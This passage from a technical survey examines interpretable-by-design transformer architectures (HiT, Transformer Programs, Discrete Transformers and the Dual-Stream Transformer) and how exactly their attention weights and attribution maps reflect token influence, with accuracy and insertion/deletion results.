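In HiT-B, each patch's contribution is a sum of 144 terms, one for each head. Arranging these sums in the layout of the image gives a map whose entries, together with the constants, add up to the class score.

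So the map does not show attention weights, and Jeanneret and colleagues say they avoid relying on those weights to produce it. As in a Backpack, the same weight can count for one outcome and against another. For example, a patch showing a gull's beak might raise the score for "gull" and lower the score for "crow".

But the restrictions do fix one problem with the weights. In every layer, $\alpha^{(l,h)}_j$ multiplies a vector that is computed from patch $j$ alone, whereas in an ordinary transformer this is true only in the first layer.

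Jeanneret and colleagues divide the constants $b_l$ and $c_0$, which belong to no patch, equally among all patches. This doesn't change the ranking, but it can change whether a patch appears to count for or against the class. If four patches contribute 3, 1, −1 and −1 and the constants total 4, the map shows 4, 2, 0 and 0, so the two patches that counted against the class look neutral. Reporting the constants separately would avoid this. The values also contain a constant, which the formula multiplies by the attention weight, so receiving attention by itself slightly raises or lowers a patch's share.

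The equations leave out normalisation too. Normalising each patch separately does not mix patches. But a standard vision transformer also normalises the classification token just before the classifier, which divides every share by a number that depends on the whole image. The shares then add up exactly only if we treat that number as fixed.

Patches can still affect one another's weights. The first layer's query is the same for every image, but later queries include information the classification token has collected from the patches, so one patch can change how much another counts. Within each softmax, a higher score for one patch also lowers the weights of the others. The shares in the map measure content influence but not this influence on weights, which is HiT's main way of relating one part of an image to another. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than the interaction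 in a standard vision transformer.

### Pooling makes the patches larger

The standard version of HiT keeps patches apart except at layers 4 and 8, where it replaces each two-by-two block of neighbouring tokens with their average. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced this pooling because a small patch processed by itself gives the later layers little information.

HiT starts with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, half the width of ViT-B's. After both pooling steps, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 16 of the original patches. Averaging is linear, but the feed-forward networks that follow are not, so there is no unique way to divide a pooled token's contribution among its patches. The map divides it equally. If a pooled token contributes 1.6 to "gull", each of its 16 patches gets 0.1, even if only one of them shows any of the bird.

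This affects most of the map, because Jeanneret and colleagues found that the final layers contributed the most to the score. They used the formula to calculate each layer's share, then checked the shares on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they removed layers or used only some of them, the changes in accuracy agreed with the shares. HiT can therefore attribute the larger part of a prediction exactly only to blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. The finer detail within a block comes only from the earlier layers.

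In a HiT without pooling, claims about influence apply to the original patches, and the maps are visibly finer. But removing pooling lowered HiT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.0% to 71.5%. The supplement to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* also reports losses on three smaller datasets, from 1.5 points for car models to 6.6 for dog breeds.

### What separation costs

Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT with standard vision transformers and with other designs meant to be interpretable. One of these, ProtoPFormer, classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes, but it still mixes information between patches.

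Another is the B-cos network, which replaces the usual linear steps with ones that push the weights to align with their inputs (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022, *B-cos Networks*). As a result, the network's computation for an image amounts to a single linear map. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to vision transformers.

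The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Every dataset except ImageNet requires distinguishing between closely related categories, such as the 200 bird species in CUB-2011. DeiT3 is a standard vision transformer whose training code Jeanneret and colleagues adapted for HiT. B and S mark the larger and smaller versions.

| Model | ImageNet | Birds (CUB) | Dogs | Cars | Aircraft | Pets |
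|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B | 83.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
| HiT-B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| B-cos-B | 74.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeiT3-S | 81.4 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
| HiT-S | 71.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 85.2 | 77.4 | 88.5 |
| B-cos-S | 69.2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ProtoPFormer-S | – | 84.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 | – | – |

HiT-B's accuracy is 5.5 to 8.6 points lower than DeiT3-B's. Jeanneret and colleagues describe this as no significant drop, which seems to understate the gap. On ImageNet, HiT-B has an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 16.4% for DeiT3-B, so it makes about 50% more mistakes. HiT does slightly better than B-cos at both sizes, but ProtoPFormer does much better than HiT-S on all three datasets on which both were tested.

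Some of the gap may be due to training. HiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.3% to 71.4% when Jeanneret and colleagues doubled its training from 300 to 600 passes through the data, and they believe it had still not converged. They also lacked the computing resources to search training settings more fully.

Another of their experiments suggests that separation itself accounts for much of the loss. They built an 18-layer HiT modelled on IdentityFormer, a network whose tokens also do not attend to one another. It reached 65.6% after 300 passes when pooling averaged separate two-by-two blocks of tokens, and 75.9% when a learned convolution combined overlapping three-by-three blocks instead. The convolution adds parameters as well as mixing, so not all of the 10-point gain comes from mixing neighbouring tokens. It also destroys the exact shares, because it lets information spread beyond each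 block.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Jeanneret and colleagues used two common tests to check their maps against the model's behaviour. The deletion test removes parts of the image in order of their importance on the map, starting with the most important. After each step, the model classifies the altered image, and the test records the probability of the model's original prediction. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against the proportion of the image removed. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly, so a lower score is better.

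The insertion test instead starts from a black or blurred copy of the image and restores the most important parts first. The probability should rise quickly, so a higher score is better.

The table compares three maps of the same HiT models, with black as the replacement. HiT's own map consists of the shares described above. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method combining a network's internal features with gradients of the class score. The third map adapts attention rollout, which traces weights through the layers. HiT's patches do not mix, so there are no routes between them to trace, and the adapted version uses the average attention weights instead.

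| Model | Map | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | CUB insertion | CUB deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT with pooling | HiT's shares | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| | Adapted rollout | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| HiT without pooling | HiT's shares | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| | Adapted rollout | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

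The comparison with rollout is close to a direct test of attention weights as explanations, in a network where each weight belongs to one patch or pooled block. The weights did worse than the shares in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. Keeping the patches apart therefore did not make the weights a good map by themselves, and they still had to be multiplied by what the values contributed to the class.

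The exception is insertion on CUB with pooling, where the weights scored 0.47 and the shares 0.36. When Jeanneret and colleagues started from a blurred image instead of a black one, the shares scored higher, at 0.52 against 0.47 for the weights. The maps and the model were the same in both tests, so the ranking depended on the starting image.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) explain in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that this choice matters because images with black squares or heavy blurring don't resemble a classifier's training images, and neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. A fall in the class probability may therefore mean that the image has lost evidence for the class, or only that it no longer resembles the training images.

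They tested this by running ResNet50, a convolutional network, on 100 bird photographs from CUB. Masking 40% of an image was enough to move the network's internal representation far from those of normal photographs. Blurring also moved the representations, though apparently less far. The problem may be milder in HiT, because a black patch cannot alter the vectors of patches outside its pooled block, though it can still change their attention weights.

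Gomez and colleagues also point out that the tests use only the order of the scores. A map that highlights one small spot gets the same result as one that spreads its emphasis over half the image, if both rank the parts identically. This matters particularly for HiT because its distinctive claim is about the size of each patch's share. The insertion and deletion scores support the ranking of the patches but do not test these sizes.

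Deletion correlation, which Gomez and colleagues propose, comes closer. It compares the score of each masked part with the resulting drop in the class score. For 11 maps from other methods and models on CUB, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57. Even HiT's shares may not correlate strongly with these drops, because masking a patch changes its key as well as its value, which can shift attention weight to or from other patches.

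Comparing maps from different models is harder still, since one model may give much higher probabilities than another for the same images. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescaled each curve by its highest and lowest values before measuring the area. After this rescaling, HiT's maps scored better on ImageNet than those of B-cos, A-ViT (which discards less useful patches as it processes an image), and a standard vision transformer with rollout or Grad-CAM. HiT also beat ProtoPFormer on CUB, but ProtoPFormer's map was the rollout matrix that it uses to filter patches, so this comparison did not test its prototypes.

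Two further checks are less informative. The centre of mass of HiT's map fell inside the box around the bird in 93.4% of the CUB test images, but photographers tend to put birds near the middle, where a map with equal scores everywhere would also have its centre. Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the classifier, and the map changed substantially. This shows that the map does not merely trace edges in the image regardless of what the model has learned, but a map can pass this check and still be inaccurate.

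Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate map shows only where the evidence was, not which features the model used. If the patch containing a gull's beak has a large share, we still can't tell whether the beak's colour or its shape mattered.

### Exact shares of patches that have already mixed

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, try to avoid HiT's loss of accuracy by leaving the mixing in place. Their model, designed for medical images, runs an ordinary pretrained vision transformer and changes only the final step. A small network gives each last-layer patch vector $e_i$ a score, a softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and a linear classifier reads the weighted sum. The score of class $k$ is then

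$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w_k \cdot e_i),$$

so each output patch has an exact share, as in HiT. A penalty during training encourages the model to concentrate its weight on a few patches, which makes the map easier to read.

But by the last layer, $e_i$ may contain information from anywhere in the image, so the top-left patch's share, even if exact, could be due to a lesion in the bottom right. Zhang and colleagues address this with a second network, which they train after the classifier. It takes a patch's vectors from before the first layer and after the last, and estimates the context the patch picked up in between. The method then compares this estimate with every input patch and highlights the matches.

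They describe the result as an approximate attribution that may not recover the true causal contributions. To make the context estimate comparable with the input patches, they reward it during training for resembling the input vector of the same patch. This reward pulls the map towards the patch's own location, even when the information came from somewhere else.

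## Transformer Programs, which give each variable its own slot

Backpacks and HiT keep sources separate by moving their content only once, directly into the sum used for the prediction. The models in *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) move content between positions in every layer, as ordinary transformers do, but store each result in its own slot. They are called Transformer Programs because, after training, software converts each model into a Python program that gives the same outputs. The design draws on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

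### Slots in the residual stream

An ordinary layer adds its output to a vector that already holds the token and everything the earlier layers computed. In a Transformer Program, the residual stream at each position is a row of separate slots, each holding one named variable. At first there are two, for the token and its position. Every attention head and feed-forward network then appends a slot for its output. For a layer with a single head $h$, the update is

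$$x_l = [\,x_{l-1}\,;\; h(x_{l-1})\,],$$

where the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. No module can write to an existing slot, so the token slot at position $j$ still holds token $j$, and nothing else, after the last layer.

Most variables are categorical, meaning they take one of $K$ values. The model stores each as $K$ numbers, with a 1 for the current value and zeros elsewhere. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads and no feed-forward networks, each position ends up with $2 + LH$ slots, so the stream gets wider with depth.

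A head learns which slot to read for its query, which for its key and which for its value. It also learns a table $m$ that pairs each query value with one key value. The head at position $i$ attends to the nearest position with a matching key and copies the value from there:

$$j^*(i) = \text{nearest } j \text{ with } k_j = m(q_i), \qquad o_i = v_{j^*(i)}.$$

If no key matches, the head attends to a marker at the start of the input, so one position always gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. Attention takes this form by the end of training, whereas some later designs sharpen softmax attention only at inference.

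A program can also include numerical heads and feed-forward networks. A numerical head adds up the values at all matching positions, so if every value is 1, it counts the matches. A feed-forward network reads two slots and writes a new categorical one. Two categorical slots can hold only $K^2$ combinations of values, so a lookup table describes the network completely. At the end, a linear classifier scores each possible answer by adding up one contribution per slot.

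### Training discrete choices

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a choice between two slots has no small adjustments. During training, Friedman and colleagues therefore replace each choice with a weighted blend of its options. If option $i$ has the learned score $z_i$, its weight is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp((z_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_n \exp((z_n + g_n)/\tau)}.$$

The random noise $g_i$ makes training try different options, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the blend favors one option. The temperature falls from 3 to 0.01 during training. Without the noise, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, but practically 100% and 0% at 0.01.

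The software then keeps the highest-scoring option for every choice and writes each head as a Python function. The code matches the discrete model exactly, but the discrete model can be much worse than the blend it came from. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an extreme example from a model that adds one- or two-digit numbers. Partway through training, the blended model got 90.5% of sums entirely right, while the program extracted at that point got 14.2%. By the end of training, when the choices had hardened, the model scored 56.1%.

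### Two heads at work

The smallest program that Friedman and colleagues describe has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The correct answer is the number that followed that letter earlier in the input, or "unknown" if the letter has not appeared before. The program made no mistakes on the test set.

The first head reads positions as both query and key, and its learned table pairs each position with the one before it. Its value is the token, so it copies the previous token. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's copy as its key. For a letter, it selects a position whose copy is the same letter, and copies the token there. For the input "a1b2b2a", the slots fill up as follows:

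| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Head 1 attends to | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Head 1 copies | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Head 2 attends to | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Head 2 copies | – | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

At position 7, the second head's query is "a". Position 2 is the only earlier position whose copied token is "a", so the head copies "1", the answer. At position 3, "b" has not occurred before, so the head attends to the start marker by default and the classifier outputs "unknown".

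In the code, the first head pairs position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm because inputs end at position 9, so no later position can use the copy.

### What each attention pattern states

The second head's weight of 1 on position 2 means that the head's output at position 7 is the token "1" from position 2, with nothing mixed in. The head is in the second layer, where an ordinary transformer's vector at position 2 would already contain part of the first "a".

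The first "a" still determines the answer, although the second head gives it no weight. If we replaced that "a" with "c", the copy at position 2 would become "c", the last "a" would have no match, and the answer would change to "unknown". This is weight-setting influence, and the induction heads of ordinary transformers have the same gap between weight and influence. But in a Transformer Program, the code shows which slot served as the key, so a reader can look up which head filled it and follow that head's weight back to the first "a".

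Some heads read another head's output as their value, which Friedman and colleagues found was more common in later layers. In those cases, the weight points to the position where the content was stored, not where it came from. But each copying head has a single source, so the content can be traced back exactly, without estimating its route by a method like attention rollout. For example, if a head at position 7 copies a slot from position 5, and an earlier head had filled that slot from position 2, the content came from position 2 alone.

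Lookup tables end such a route because they combine two inputs non-linearly, though the table does list what every combination would produce.

A weight of 1 also doesn't mean the output would change without that source. In "b2b2b", both 2s follow a "b", and the second head selects the nearer one. If we change the middle "b" to "c", the head selects the earlier 2 and gives the same answer. The attention pattern measures content influence exactly, but not total influence.

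### Accuracy on algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven tasks previously used to illustrate RASP, with inputs of up to 8 tokens (16 for the bracket tasks). They measured the share of output tokens that were correct, which can be high even when many complete answers contain an error. The table therefore also gives the share of complete answers that were correct, using models that Lee and colleagues trained separately. Both columns report the best of many runs. The last column gives the length of Friedman and colleagues' programs after automatic pruning.

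| Task | Correct tokens | Correct complete answers | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79% | 99.79% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 100% | 160 |
| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often | 98.40% | 97.45% | 423 |
| Sort the input | 99.83% | 100% | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 16.45% | 666 |
| Check nesting, one bracket type | 99.30% | 98.60% | 892 |
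| Check nesting, two bracket types | 99.09% | 95.75% | 733 |

Training is unreliable. When Lee and colleagues trained models to count tokens that occur equally often, accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% depending on the random starting point.

Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, except those based on counting occurrences, for which Transformer Programs have a special head. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and then the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but Transformer Programs declined more. In the hardest setting, the gap between them was over 50%.

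Their follow-up on reversing inputs suggests that the main problem is finding a good program, not expressing one. Two layers with one head each are enough to reverse an input of any length, but a model of this size trained from random values got only 23% to 24% of tokens right on inputs of length 16 with a vocabulary of 16. When they set the slots and matching rules by hand and left the rest to training, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs and 80.8% in the third. When they left only the second head's choice of slots to training, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

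### Accuracy on text

For ordinary text, Friedman and colleagues describe each word with several categorical variables, which the model learns, because a slot with a separate value for every word would be too wide. Their best program for named-entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations, used four variables with 32 values each.

This weakens the reading of attention as token-to-token influence. One value of one variable covers many words, including "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". When a head copies that value from the previous word, it makes the label "location" more likely. The head's attention weight identifies the source position exactly, but the head copies only the group that the word belongs to.

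The table compares the programs with standard transformers and with simple baselines. For named entities, the baseline gives each word its most frequent label. For the other tasks, it classifies a text by its words, ignoring their order.

| Task | Simple baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question (accuracy) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
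| Film-review sentiment (accuracy) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective (accuracy) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic (accuracy) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

These results are less impressive than they look. On sentiment and subjectivity, a method that ignored word order did about as well as either network, so the tasks hardly test whether a program can use context. The standard transformers were also small and started from pretrained word vectors, rather than being pretrained language models such as BERT. Named entity recognition provides the best evidence for the programs, because labelling each word by itself did much worse on that task. None of the experiments involved generating text.

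### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make good programs easier to find. They changed the formula for the blend so that it gives many options a weight of exactly zero late in training. They also added position information to the numerical heads and gave each categorical head a second way of scoring keys:

$$A_i = g\,A_i^{\text{match}} + (1-g)\,A_i^{\text{score}}.$$

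The learned gate $g$ depends on how uncertain the matching rule is. The new scores are more flexible, but if the two parts select different positions, the blend can split a head's weight between them. The head then no longer has the single source that makes the original patterns easy to read.

In their experiments, accuracy on counting equally frequent tokens rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, and on ranking by frequency from 76.4% to 80.8%. Accuracy on reversing inputs still fell at larger scale, from 99.99% to 83.1% at length 16, and to 59.4% when the vocabulary size was also 16. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit on frequency ranking. With their own implementation of the changes, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

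### Extracting formulas from a Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the slots to arithmetic. In its Discrete Transformer, each slot holds a single number. An attention head copies a number unchanged from one position, and small feed-forward networks each combine two slots. The output is a weighted sum of all the slots.

Converting this model to code takes more interpretation than converting a Transformer Program. For each head, the software tests whether it attends to the position a fixed distance back or to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small network, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the network's outputs. It then substitutes these pieces into one another, starting from the model's output.

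When the task was to add the last two numbers, the result simplified to $y_t = x_t + x_{t-1}$. For the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, it was

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t x_{t-1}.$$

The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They came close on binary addition (0.99) and balanced parentheses (0.98), but failed on tasks labelled "div_3" (0.67) and "magnetic" (0.02). MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, reached 1.00 on 21 of the 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, with typical errors below 0.01. MIPS does not apply to these tasks. Inputs normally had a fixed length of 10.

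Zhang and colleagues studied a model that returns the larger of the last two numbers. It normally used attention to copy the previous number and a small network to compare it with the current one. When they removed the small networks, attention selected the larger number directly. The two models solve the same task with different attention patterns, and each pattern correctly describes its own model. This bears on the old question of whether an attention map can be the only explanation.

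### Programs too long to understand

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a long program may be no easier to understand than a network. One sorting program, for example, is about 300 lines long and uses many partial rules instead of a general method. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, and each match makes certain answers more likely.

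Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence for the objection. Their programs for ranking tokens by frequency have over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. They traced the second answer through the code and found a head that had correctly counted four 4s. The classifier's scores were as follows:

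| Contribution | Score for "3" | Score for "4" |
|---|---|---|
| All other slots | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

So a correct count led the model to choose the wrong answer. Every number in the table is exact, but the numbers don't show why these weights work on other inputs. Lee and colleagues say they could explain particular answers but did not recover the full algorithm.

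Friedman and colleagues reply that a reader can treat a large program as a collection of small functions, each understandable by itself, and step through it with an ordinary debugger. This reply is convincing for tracing one prediction to its source tokens, but less so for predicting what the program will do on a new input, because the functions interact.

Still, reading code can reveal the cause of a fault. Lee and colleagues had a program for counting occurrences that made no mistakes on its test set, but a verification tool found that it answered "six" when the input was seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly, but its classifier had no label for seven because no training example had needed one. Some errors in a similar model involved six occurrences, so the missing label was not the only fault. Lee and colleagues retrained five models with more examples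 of large counts, and all five answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

Shorter programs would be a more direct answer. Lai-Dang and colleagues reduced a program for classifying questions from 5,520 lines to 827, counting only active rules and operations, though they acknowledge that complexity can still make a program hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues penalised unnecessary slots in the output sum of an oversized model, which shortened one program from 78 lines to 22, another from 85 to 42, and a third from 96 to 34.

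The shortest programs come from ordinary transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a program in which every route through the layers has its own variable, then remove whatever has little effect on the output. This reduced the program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text from 16,201,616 lines to 3. They also recovered the same two steps as in the letter-and-number program from a model that copies strings without repeated tokens.

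These programs are approximations. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90% of inputs, and the method also requires replacing normalisation with a linear step. Among models that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on, it worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on every model that could not handle longer inputs. All the models were small, and each had a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

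## The Dual-Stream Transformer, which separates token and context

Transformer Programs make content traceable by turning attention into hard choices, which are difficult to train. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) restricts the network much less. Its language model keeps softmax attention and feed-forward networks but splits the residual stream at each position in two. The *token stream* starts as the token's embedding and holds information that comes from embeddings. The *context stream* starts at zero and collects what the layers compute from context.

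### What a layer reads and where it writes

Write $t_j$ and $c_j$ for the token stream and context stream at position $j$. Queries and keys come from their sum, while values come from the token stream alone:

$$q_i = N(t_i + c_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_j = N(t_j + c_j)\,W_K, \qquad v_j = N(t_j)\,W_V,$$

where $N$ is normalisation. The feed-forward network also reads the sum. So the context stream can affect where a head attends, but no head can carry its contents to another position.

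Let $a_i$ be the attention layer's output at position $i$ and $f_i$ the feed-forward network's output there. In the default mode, attention writes to the token stream and the feed-forward network writes to the context stream:

$$t_i^{(l)} = t_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}, \qquad c_i^{(l)} = c_i^{(l-1)} + f_i^{(l)}.$$

With a *frozen token stream*, both write to the context stream, and the token stream never changes:

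$$t_i^{(l)} = e_i, \qquad c_i^{(l)} = c_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}.$$

In either mode, the model adds the two streams after the last layer, normalises the sum and turns it into scores for the next token.

"Frozen" means that the vectors stay the same from layer to layer. Kerce and Fox explain in an appendix to a companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (2026), that training still adjusts the embeddings. In the main text, they write that the token stream receives no gradient updates, but that can't be literally true, because an embedding learns only from gradients that reach it.

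### Multiplying weights in the default mode

In the default mode, a position's token stream holds a mixture of tokens by layer 2, so an attention weight in that layer applies to a position rather than a token, as in an ordinary transformer.

The mixture is much easier to undo, though. Feed-forward outputs go to the context stream, which is never used to compute values, so only attention and normalisation lie between an embedding and a later value. Both are linear if we hold the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factors fixed. The token stream at every layer is then a sum of transformed embeddings, plus constants that don't come from any token.

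Take two layers with one head each, write $M^{(l)}$ for the product $W_V W_O$ in layer $l$, and leave out normalisation. The token stream at position $i$ is then

$$t_i^{(2)} = e_i + \sum_j \alpha^{(1)}_{ij} e_j M^{(1)} + \sum_j \alpha^{(2)}_{ij} e_j M^{(2)} + \sum_k \Big(\sum_j \alpha^{(2)}_{ij}\alpha^{(1)}_{jk}\Big) e_k M^{(1)} M^{(2)}.$$

The term in brackets multiplies weights across layers, as in the virtual heads of an attention-only transformer. In effect, the default mode runs an attention-only transformer inside the token stream, while a separate non-linear network helps set the weights.

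With six layers of six heads, content can take 7⁶ (117,649) routes through the layers. Software can avoid listing them by carrying a separate vector for each input token through the layers, as DecompX does for BERT, and adding up the results. Within the token stream, this method needs no rule for dividing feed-forward outputs among the input tokens, because no feed-forward output enters that stream.

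There is a close link to attention rollout. Suppose the model has one head per layer, the matrices $M^{(l)}$ leave vectors unchanged, and there is no normalisation. If $E$ holds the embeddings as rows and $A^{(l)}$ the attention weights, the token stream is

$$T^{(2)} = (I + A^{(2)})(I + A^{(1)})\,E.$$

Rollout multiplies the matrices $0.5\,I + 0.5\,A^{(l)}$, each of which is half of $I + A^{(l)}$, so it gives the correct shares. It assumes an equal split between old and new content, which is true of this simplified transformer but only a guess for an ordinary one. A trained model has several heads, each with its own matrices and scaling factors, so the reader also has to multiply those along each route.

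### Adding weights in the frozen mode

Freezing the token stream removes the products. With $h$ numbering the heads, the final vector at position $i$, before the last normalisation, is

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_l \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}\, u^{(l,h)}_j + \sum_l f_i^{(l)}, \qquad u^{(l,h)}_j = N(e_j)\, W_V^{(l,h)} W_O^{(l,h)}.$$

In every layer, each attention weight now multiplies a vector that comes only from the token at position $j$. (The vector also reflects the token's position if the frozen stream includes it, as it does in Kerce and Fox's comparison with a standard transformer.) In a model with 36 heads, each source token has 36 attention terms, one per head, and these terms add together.

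Normalising the values causes no trouble either, because it acts on an embedding that never changes, so the result could go into a lookup table with the rest of $u^{(l,h)}_j$. In the default mode, however, the scaling factor at a position depends on what attention has added there, so a reader has to record it for each text.

The three-token example used for rollout makes the contrast concrete. In layer 1, position B gave 0.9 of its attention to A, and C attended only to itself. With the same simplifications as before, position C ends up with these amounts of each embedding:

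| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-2 attention weight | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Default mode: whole token stream after layer 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 2.20 |
| Default mode: as shares | 23% | 22% | 55% |
| Frozen mode: added by layer-2 attention | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Frozen mode: added by attention in both layers | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The default-mode shares are the attention rollout scores. In the frozen mode, the layer-2 weights can be read directly, and the total is the sum of the two layers' maps.

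Kerce and Fox conclude that attention patterns in the frozen mode directly reveal which source tokens influence each position. This is true of the content that attention adds, but the formula for $x_i$ also contains the feed-forward outputs $f_i^{(l)}$. Each is a non-linear function of everything attention has collected at position $i$, so there is no unique way to divide it among tokens. Backpacks avoid this problem because they have no such term. Tokens also have influence through the queries and keys, which read both streams, and the attention weights alone do not account for that influence.

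Freezing also limits what the model can compute. When an ordinary transformer reads "New York", it can build a representation of the city at "York" that every later position can copy. In a default-mode model, later positions can copy a vector from "York" that includes some of "New", but not what the feed-forward network computed from the pair. With a frozen stream, a later position has to fetch the embeddings of "New" and "York" separately and combine them itself.

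### Separate scores in DeBERTa

In a follow-up paper, Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, names DeBERTa, a successor to BERT from Microsoft, as the inspiration for the two streams. DeBERTa makes a different separation. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, represent each word with one vector for its content and another for its position relative to other words. The score that goes into the softmax is then a sum of three terms:

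$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{q^c_i \cdot k^c_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{q^c_i \cdot k^r_{\delta(i,j)}}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{k^c_j \cdot q^r_{\delta(j,i)}}_{\text{position–content}},$$

where $c$ marks content, $r$ marks relative position, and $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance from $i$ to $j$. The model divides the sum by a constant before the softmax. He and colleagues give the example of "deep" and "learning", which depend on each other much more when they are next to each other than when they are in different sentences. Separate terms make it easy for the model to learn this.

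DeBERTa's values, however, come from the ordinary content vectors, which each layer updates with context. After the first layer, its attention weights therefore multiply vectors that already combine information from several tokens, as BERT's do. He and colleagues introduce attention as a weight that "gauges the influence each word has on another", but their design doesn't make that reading any safer. Their aim was accuracy, and their large model scored 91.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on about twice as much data.

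DeBERTa and the Dual-Stream Transformer are almost opposites. All DeBERTa layers share the same relative-position vectors, which form a kind of frozen stream, but the model uses them only to compute attention scores. A reader could work out how much of a DeBERTa score comes from distance and how much from content, but not which tokens the moved content came from. In a Dual-Stream Transformer with a frozen stream, the reader knows which tokens the moved content came from, but the scores depend on everything in both streams.

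### Mixing between heads

Kerce and Fox also restrict how heads exchange information. Each head owns a slice of the stream. With eight heads and a width of 512, for example, a slice is 64 numbers. In an ordinary transformer, the value and output matrices let any number affect any other. They compare this *dense* mixing with three alternatives:

| Mixing | What it does to a vector | Parameters (width 512, 8 heads) |
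|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves it unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Transforms each slice with its own matrix | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Adds whole slices together, each multiplied by one number | 64 |
| Dense | Transforms the whole vector with one matrix | 262,144 |

These choices apply to the value and output steps of attention and, separately, to the feed-forward network. The model also normalises each slice on its own. Queries and keys always use dense mixing, so even "fully independent" heads can affect one another's attention.

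All four kinds of mixing work within one position, so none of them changes which token a value came from. Even with dense mixing, each value in a frozen stream still comes from a single token. The restrictions on mixing are meant instead to make the heads distinguishable.

Kronecker mixing does give the reader something useful, because its coefficients are plain numbers. If $V$ and $O$ are the tables of numbers for the value and output steps, and $e_{j,h}$ is slice $h$ of the embedding after normalisation, then slice $m$ of the attention output receives from token $j$

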